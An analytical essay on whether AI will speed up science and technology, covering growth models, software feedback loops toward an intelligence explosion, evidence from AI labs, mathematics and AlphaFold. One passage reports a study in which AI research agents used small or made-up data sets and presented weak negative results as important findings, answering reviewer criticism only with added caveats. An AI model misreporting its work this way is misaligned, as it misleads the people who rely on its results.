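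In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this industrial expansion into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. That fits the arithmetic above, because copying a factory takes no new ideas, while each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

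Industrial growth would in turn speed up research, since more power stations and chip factories could run more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for when the two together keep accelerating. They assume that machines do all the work and that part of output pays for research. Growth then speeds up without limit if:

c + λ/β > 1

Today the exponent on capital, c, is about 0.3 and λ/β is about 0.32, so their sum is only 0.62. If machines replaced labour completely, doubling the machines would double output even without new ideas, so c would be 1 and the sum would be 1.32. Raising c to 0.7 would be enough to bring the sum above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% a year this century, but they warn that the calculation takes growth models far beyond the data that support them.

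### Which would come first, and the early signs

Erdil and Besiroglu have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. In an interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but expect the economy to double every year or two, with AGI arriving in 2045 or later. People who agree that output would grow first can still disagree widely about when. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects transformative AI in 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett in 10 to 15.

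The possible orders would look different early on:

| Early sign | Technology first | Output first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measures of technology, such as the energy a kilogram of battery stores | Improve several times faster in many fields | Improve at about the old pace | Improve several times faster in many fields |
| Jobs outside research | Change little | AI takes over many of them | AI takes over many of them |
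| Production of robots, machinery and electricity | Grows at about the old pace | Rises steeply | Rises steeply |

The clearest prediction comes from Erdil and Barnett, who expect several waves of automation to displace workers in many industries, visibly enough to change public opinion, before AI brings explosive progress in medicine or anything else. They would be wrong if new drugs and materials arrived ten times faster while most office workers still had their old jobs.

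Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers at the start of an industrial expansion. Prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people before robots replaced them, so an observer could draw the wrong conclusion from factory employment for a while.

Spending on AI doesn't show whether faster output growth or faster technological progress would come first, either. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme combined. But a data centre can switch between running AI researchers and AI accountants, so it would be more useful to know how much computing power goes to each.

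AI research could also be the only research that speeds up at first. AI models would then get better and cheaper much faster than before, while batteries and drugs improved at their usual pace. Technology as a whole would speed up next if companies and governments used the better models in laboratories that could run enough experiments. If they used them in offices and factories, output would speed up next.

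## The case that AI yields more papers without more progress

The earlier calculations assume that extra research effort speeds up progress, even where slow experiments or harder ideas reduce the benefit. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether this is true of science as currently practised. They point out that the number of papers published annually grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on every available measure. They expect AI to widen this gap between production and progress, because it makes papers quicker to produce without removing whatever holds back discovery. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay comes from a toll booth.

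### How more papers could slow science down

Scientists have time to read only a small share of what their colleagues write. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten of them contain an important new idea, and each scientist can read 100. A scientist who picks papers at random finds, on average, one important idea a year. If AI doubles the number of papers without adding any important ideas, she finds one every two years. If the number of important ideas doubles too, she still finds only one a year.

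Scientists choose what to read partly by reputation, which favours established ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes a great many papers, attention goes to papers that are already well cited. Universities make this worse when they hire and promote people by counting papers. A young scientist who needs ten papers in five years would be unwise to spend all five years on one risky idea.

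AI could also fill the literature with errors. Narayanan and Kapoor collected over 600 papers, from 30 fields, in which researchers had misused machine learning, for example by training a model on the same data they later used to test it. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one made-up reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.

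Accurate predictions can also lead researchers to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe still predicted the planets' movements well, because they added another small circle to a planet's path whenever a prediction failed. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will help other fields improve their predictions while keeping wrong theories. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which an AI model trained on ten million planetary orbits learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity.

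A mild version of this argument means that α falls in the idea production function, since α covers how well scientific institutions work. AI would still help, but by less than you would expect from the extra research effort. In the extreme version, where producing more papers slows progress, λ would be below zero and adding AI researchers would make things worse.

The extreme version depends on why progress has slowed relative to effort. If scientists have already made the easy discoveries, the gap between papers and progress reflects falling research productivity, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's 620-fold figure already allows for. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation, because better tools keep opening new fields, such as genetics and computer science, with easy discoveries of their own. But an excess of papers doesn't explain the chip industry very well, since research productivity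 also fell sharply there even though companies profit from better chips and not from publications.

### Whether adoption takes decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They expect the invention of AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption to happen at different speeds. Companies that care about their reputation are slow to use AI for important tasks, because some have seen careless projects fail badly. Narayanan and Kapoor think science has the opposite problem, since scientists adopt AI much faster than journals and universities can check the results. The number of papers that use AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022.

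Slow adoption outside science would delay new technology's effects on everyday life more than it would delay discovery. It could still hold back research that depends on new equipment, since a better microscope helps only the laboratories that have bought one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their forecast and argues that some of their predictions about how well AI can forecast and persuade have already failed or soon will.

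### What happens to scientists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI papers from titles and abstracts, and checked its choices against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

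Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how wide a region samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower and clustered in research areas with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers crowd around popular problems without building new fields together.

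The 4.63% is a difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, though people sometimes misread it as a change over time. Since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, they could be narrower than the rest without science as a whole covering fewer topics. Many of them used methods much older than today's language models, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes.

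Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't can't by itself show that AI made the difference. A well-funded laboratory can afford both AI specialists and a lot of experiments. Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users by chance, so AI users would publish more on average even if AI had no effect on their output. In the part of the study that follows careers, anyone with at least one AI paper counts as a user. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance.

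Hao and colleagues found that the gap persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which makes it more likely that AI contributed, but they say they can't fully establish the cause. Their estimate has also changed a lot between versions. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), a submission to two US senators, quoted an earlier version in which AI users published only 67% more papers. The cause of the narrower range of topics is also uncertain. If AI works best where data are plentiful, AI papers will cluster there whether or not scientists gave up other topics to write them.

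Other evidence suggests that research using AI is more novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that such research scores higher on measures of novelty and on citations, although the result depends on how researchers use AI. Protein research also shifted towards unknown structures after AlphaFold2, which is hard to describe as a retreat to familiar topics.

### Language models and the quality of papers

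Following the same scientists before and after they start using AI is a better way to look for an effect. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To estimate when each scientist had started writing with a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those of the human authors.

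After that point, scientists posted 36% more papers than similar colleagues to a repository that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The difference was 53% in a biology repository and 60% in one for the social sciences, law and humanities. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in English.

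Some of the extra papers may contain extra research. If a scientist spent a quarter of her time writing and AI did all of it for her, she could do a third more research. To judge quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each preprint by June 2024. More complex language went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. Reviewers' scores for over 7,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

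Editors can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, so good papers are harder to find as the number of papers grows. This doesn't show that the average paper got worse. The same scientists also began to cite slightly more recent and less famous work, and more books, so language models may have helped them read more widely.

Some of the rise in output may come from how Kusumegi and colleagues date AI adoption. They can detect that someone has started using AI only when that person posts a paper, so the apparent starting date is more likely to fall in a productive period. Their data end before AI companies released models that reason at length or search the literature on their own.

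### When AI draws researchers to familiar ground

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans models how AI's effect on scientists' choice of topics could change as AI improves. He represents questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. In the model, AI can fill in the answers between two known points if the gap isn't too wide. For example, if doctors know what a drug does at doses of 10 and 50 milligrams, AI can predict its effect at 30 milligrams but not at 100. Scientists choose how far beyond existing knowledge to work, and they earn more when their discoveries improve other people's decisions.

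A simplified version leaves out the cost of research and the risk of failure. In suitable units, the benefit of a discovery at distance d from the edge of existing knowledge, for distances up to 4, is:

benefit without AI = d − d²/6

The second term is the loss from uncertainty about the questions in between. If AI can bridge the gap, that loss disappears and the benefit is d.

Without AI, the best distance is 3, which gives a benefit of 1.5. If AI can bridge a gap of only 1, working within its range would give a benefit of 1, so scientists ignore it and stay at 3. If it can bridge a gap of 2, they get a benefit of 2 by moving back from 3 to 2, closer to familiar ground. If it can bridge a gap of 5, they go out to 5, further than without AI.

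Gans considers the retreat efficient because people who use research gain more from complete answers in a smaller area. But it may be less attractive in the long run. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans 2025) finds that AI with limited coverage encourages small advances that may help in the short term but slow the arrival of new ideas, while AI with broad coverage encourages exploration and faster long-run growth.

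In these results, AI helps the people who apply knowledge. Another version of Gans's *A Quest for AI Knowledge* also gives AI to the scientists, which draws them towards established fields, where it makes their work easier. Bazzichi and colleagues find that the order can reverse when firms compete. In their model, automating a small part of research can favour radical ideas, but automating a large part favours small improvements, because rivals would overtake a radical invention before it had earned much. AI's effect on the choice of topics therefore depends on how capable it is, who uses it and what they earn from a discovery.

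### Measures of research productivity that disagree

Researchers have measured the results of science in several ways, and the trends don't match.

| Measure | Trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Rising fast, especially for authors who use AI | AI makes papers cheaper to write |
| Citations | Higher for papers that use AI | Attention can shift without any new knowledge |
| Disruption | Falling as a share of all papers | Citation habits change over time |
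| Patents | Rising per unit of R&D in US firms | Firms can split one invention into several patents |
| Performance of a technology, such as transistors per chip | Steady for decades in chips, but with many more researchers | Many fields have no agreed measure |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Park and colleagues, who found that disruptive work makes up a shrinking share of papers, although the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant. They also cite Clancy's analysis of Nobel Prizes, which found that about 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. Either great discoveries have become rarer or people take longer to recognise them.

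The measures can give very different results for a single advance, such as AlphaFold. Its developers won a share of a Nobel Prize for it, but the disruption measure classes it as not disruptive, and a count of papers gives it the same weight as any other publication.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing total progress with research productivity, which is progress relative to the resources that go into it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that productivity has clearly fallen but that the trend in total progress is less clear. The performance of technology, such as how much energy a battery can store, is the best of these measures for judging AI where it is available, because publishing more papers does not by itself improve it.

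### Whether the findings apply to AI that does research itself

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. A reader of *Could AI slow science?* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI that is much like the language models of July 2025, while people who predict a century of progress in a decade are thinking of very different future systems.

The objection works well where the argument relies on the limits of human researchers. AI systems doing research could read every paper in their field, and they wouldn't need to publish to keep a job. Hao and colleagues compare the careers of human scientists, so we can't infer from their results how fast a laboratory run by AI would make discoveries.

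It works less well against the worry about human understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the mathematician William Thurston solved so many problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others left the field even though many interesting questions remained. AI that solved open problems in bulk could drive people out of other fields in the same way. This would matter less for progress if AI carried on the research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that results may matter more than understanding in weather forecasting or making new materials. But people would still need to understand enough to decide which results to trust.

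AI systems that do research might also choose the wrong questions. Developers train and test them on problems with measurable results, so the systems may favour such problems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of solid-state batteries. An AI system may try to improve how well a material conducts ions because people gave it that goal, when the real obstacle is making the battery cheaply. A million such systems might find many excellent conductors without producing a better battery.

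Errors would also remain a problem. If a discovery relies on 20 earlier results, each 95% likely to be right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A century of progress in a decade would require long chains of discoveries, so AIs would have to check results about as fast as they produced them. Checking is quick when a computer can run a program or verify a proof, so errors should hold back software and mathematics much less than medicine, where checking a result can take a clinical trial.

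## Evidence from AI research and mathematics

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear first in fields where experiments are easy to run. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and AI researchers run their experiments on computers.

A speed-up can mean three things in these fields. People may finish tasks faster, such as writing a program. They may produce more results, such as papers or proofs. Or the field may progress faster, so that AI models improve more in a year or mathematicians settle important questions sooner. A researcher who writes programs in half the time won't double her output if she spends most of the week deciding what to test. Even if she did double it, the field would gain little if nobody needed the extra results. The claim about a century of progress in a decade concerns whole fields, so evidence about tasks and results supports it only indirectly.

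### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Unlike other fields, AI research creates a product that can do research, which makes a software feedback loop possible even if companies add no hardware. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Suppose a fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. If two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run two AI researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, those two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

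Now suppose that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly, so the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this pattern never ended, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would stop it at some point, but AI could improve a great deal before then. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

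Eth and Davidson express this condition as a single number, r. It is the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and the loop speeds up if r is above 1. In the idea production function, r is λ/β, the ratio that Bloom and colleagues' data put at about 0.32 for the US economy. Each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, while if r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last. Even in the
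 second case, if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. AI could therefore improve very quickly for a while even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep progress accelerating.

To estimate r, Forethought compares how fast software has improved with how fast the amount of research has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These figures leave out some gains, such as new abilities and better ways of using a trained model. After allowing for these gains, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4.

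But the data come from a period when researchers had more computing power each year. More chips let them run more experiments, and each increase in scale may have made new, easy discoveries possible. With the number of chips fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to about 0.5 to 2, so the loop might or might not speed up.

Training a new model can also take months, however good the researchers are. Eth and Davidson think this would delay the loop more than prevent it, because gains in training efficiency can also be used to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve it.

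### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan and colleagues drew attention partly because of who wrote it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their earlier estimates.

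Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and an AI model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. These figures imply 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

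For r, they use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and two of the three extend below 1.

The estimate of a year and a half also depends on an unusually high value of λ. Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Most economists expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about two years. If λ were 0.75, it would take two and a half. The loop would still accelerate in both cases, but more slowly, so people would have more time to notice.

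They judge that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. For this they cite Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who worked out how strong the loop is now. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if:

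a × b × c > 1

Here a is the return to research, which corresponds to r when AI contributes to research just as people do. b is the proportional gain in research effort when a model improves by one index point, and c is the number of index points that AI gains when software efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale).

Cunningham and colleagues set a at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Based on data from past models, c is about 6.5. The product is therefore above 1 if b is more than 1/6.5, that is, if each extra index point raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

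They compare this with productivity gains at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent (an AI system that can write and run programs by itself). Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and the staff's work is only one input to research.

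However, the result is sensitive to the assumptions. Some estimates put the growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the inputs to research still tripled, a would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, which is below 9%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, so their finding that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself could soon be out of date.

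Experiments could also slow the feedback loop, even in a field where each one is cheap. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train the final versions of its models, with most of the rest going to experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that better software alone couldn't sustain an acceleration. Nobody knows yet whether they have to, because researchers can sometimes predict a large model's behavior from much smaller ones.

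A self-sustaining loop might also speed up AI software while doing little for most other fields. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to measure, and some of these offer only limited gains. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, perfect programming can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get much better at easily measured work without improving as fast at tasks whose results are hard to check.

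### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues cite the following:

| Figure | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Who does the task, not how fast |
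| Lines of code that an Anthropic engineer adds per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More output, of unknown value |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D that AI does with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Who does the task, not how fast |
| How much more productive Anthropic's staff think Claude makes them | About fourfold in spring 2026 | Faster tasks, as people perceive them |
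| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Better choices within a project |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs coding AI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | An input to research |

None of these figures measures how fast the field is progressing. The share of code written by AI is the easiest to misread. If AI writes 80% of the code, that doesn't mean engineers get five times as much done. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The 26% figure is more relevant, since it covers research as well as programming. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company can hand over the easiest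 quarter of its work to AI without speeding up the rest.

Staff estimates come closer to measuring a speed-up, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, AI made 16 experienced programmers slower, and their estimates of its effect on their working time were too favorable by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about today's models, but the tendency to overestimate AI's help may well have persisted.

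Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and doctoral students, how much AI had increased the speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median estimates were threefold for speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold for value, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive display of her data that would have taken her days to make but adds little to the project.

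Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. Two of them had public results METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the value. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may like AI more than most. If Anthropic's staff had actually become twice as productive instead of four times, the gain per index point would be about 4%, compared with the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculate.

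### From productive researchers to faster progress

More productive researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power and data. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, so it didn't find a sustained twofold acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It interprets Anthropic's statement to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that five times faster would be enough.

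If the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to some power, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2, while Redwood's guess implies about 0.43. If Claude made researchers four times as fast, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's figures and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

From August to October 2026, METR looked at the pace of progress more directly by examining internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewing staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and rules out faster growth in the computing power used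 for training as the cause.

This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up progress in a field and not only individual researchers' work. It is newer than Anthropic's own estimate, so both could have been right at the time. But it covers one company and tasks with clear measures of success, where AI would be expected to improve fastest. METR also found that AI mainly helps human researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. A doubled pace is a large change, but the feedback loop would require the pace to keep rising.

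AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in its index to early 2024, about a year before Anthropic released its first coding agent. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The most useful figures for Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would be how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

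### When AI does a whole research project

AI that speeds up programming leaves people to choose the questions and judge the answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do those things too, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that weren't yet public. The researchers gave each paper's research question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents could search the web but couldn't look up the answers. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

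They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were much like the human researchers'. But they tested the ideas on small data sets they had put together by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half the money for the model unspent.

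Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, and they did not design a better study.

Two papers are too few to show how often AI would fail. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have argued that AI could slow science, co-wrote the study. Still, the scores are probably too low to be explained by bias. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. AI companies have since released stronger models, which could be tested the same way.

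Chan and colleagues also mention an AI system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that its developers had submitted three papers and only one passed. Peer review also involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

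AI does best when a computer can score the result. For example, it has beaten experts at making small language models train faster and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. These are contributions to AI research, but someone had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. So far, the evidence fits Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that progress will speed up first on problems like these.

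*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) found a similar weakness in economics when it compared 912 papers written by AI with 41 from two leading journals. Only seven of the AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both idea and execution, and poorer ideas accounted for about 71% of the overall gap in quality. AI models judged the papers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Mathematics

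Mathematical questions can be as open-ended as those in any science, but a computer can check the answers. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. AI systems can therefore attempt millions of proofs and learn from reliable feedback about which ones work. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems while messier fields advance slowly.

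In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The release includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, whoever or whatever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The manuscripts without formal proofs take much more work to check, and until that is done their results are only claims. If it took an expert a week to check one, checking 722 would take one person about 14 years.

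The release therefore shows that AI can produce many more results, at least where formal proofs exist. The number 722 doesn't measure how much faster mathematics is progressing, since mathematicians might have found some of the results trivial to prove or not worth proving. It also doesn't show how often the model fails, since a model that can choose among thousands of problems can produce hundreds of proofs even if most of its attempts fail.

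Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set is a better test of how often AI succeeds, because it uses a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget. AI solved two of its 68 open problems within the budget, or about 3%. Even two solutions are new knowledge, because people had tried and failed to answer these questions. But at that success rate, AI is still far from settling most of the questions mathematicians give it.

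The two figures don't contradict each other, because the models, the budgets and the ways of choosing problems may all differ. Repeating the Erdős test with new models at the same budget would show how fast AI is improving at open problems. To find out whether mathematics itself is progressing faster, mathematicians could list the problems they now consider most important, then record how many are solved each year and how often other work builds on the solutions. If AI produced thousands of correct proofs but the most important problems still took as long to solve as before, slow physical experiments wouldn't explain it, because mathematics has almost none.

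## Evidence from biology, medicine and materials

Biologists and materials scientists, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for slow physical experiments. In biology, AI has already replaced months of laboratory work with minutes of computing at one important step, which provides some evidence of how a large speedup in one step affects the rest of the work.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In about fifty years, laboratories have published around 130,000 distinct structures, which cover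 less than 0.1% of known proteins.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. It searches related proteins from many organisms for statistical patterns that indicate which amino acids probably lie close together once the chain has folded. Every two years, developers test such programs on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges treat as equal to an experimental result. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

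MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. That is 1,500 hours per structure, or about nine months of one person's working time. The 80-year estimate only makes sense if laboratories keep getting faster. Hill and Stein put the public database of experimental structures at about 250,000 entries, growing by 10% a year. At that growth rate, it would reach 200 million in about 70 years. If it kept adding 25,000 structures a year, as it does now, it would take about 8,000 years.

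Both figures overstate the gain to science, because nobody would have paid to determine most of these structures. Hill and Stein looked at about 550,000 proteins that expert curators consider especially relevant. Between 2017 and 2024, only 14% of them had a paper in the curators' list on anything other than their structure.

Biologists also learn less from a prediction than from an experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of around 100 structures, in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in meaningfully wrong positions. AlphaFold2 usually shows a protein in its default shape, while drug designers want to know its shape with a drug attached. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review of the program, lists the binding of small molecules and the effects of single mutations among the things AlphaFold couldn't yet predict. The first limit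 has since eased, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict how small molecules bind to many proteins.

### What biologists did with the structures

Hill and Stein find that, up to early 2024, biologists submitted about as many experimental structures as before and were still starting new projects. This suggests that predictions can't fully replace experiments, because laboratories should otherwise have stopped doing many of them.

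AlphaFold's predictions did make the experiments easier. To work out a protein's structure from X-ray data, researchers usually start from a similar known structure. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no known relative than for other proteins. By the end of the study, the gap was under ten points, and more than half of the researchers who used the shortcut on such proteins started from an AlphaFold prediction.

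Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on later research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that didn't. AlphaFold revealed far more about the unsolved proteins. After its release, basic research on them rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Part of that increase may reflect biologists switching between proteins rather than doing more research overall. It also started from a low base, since the solved proteins had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each.

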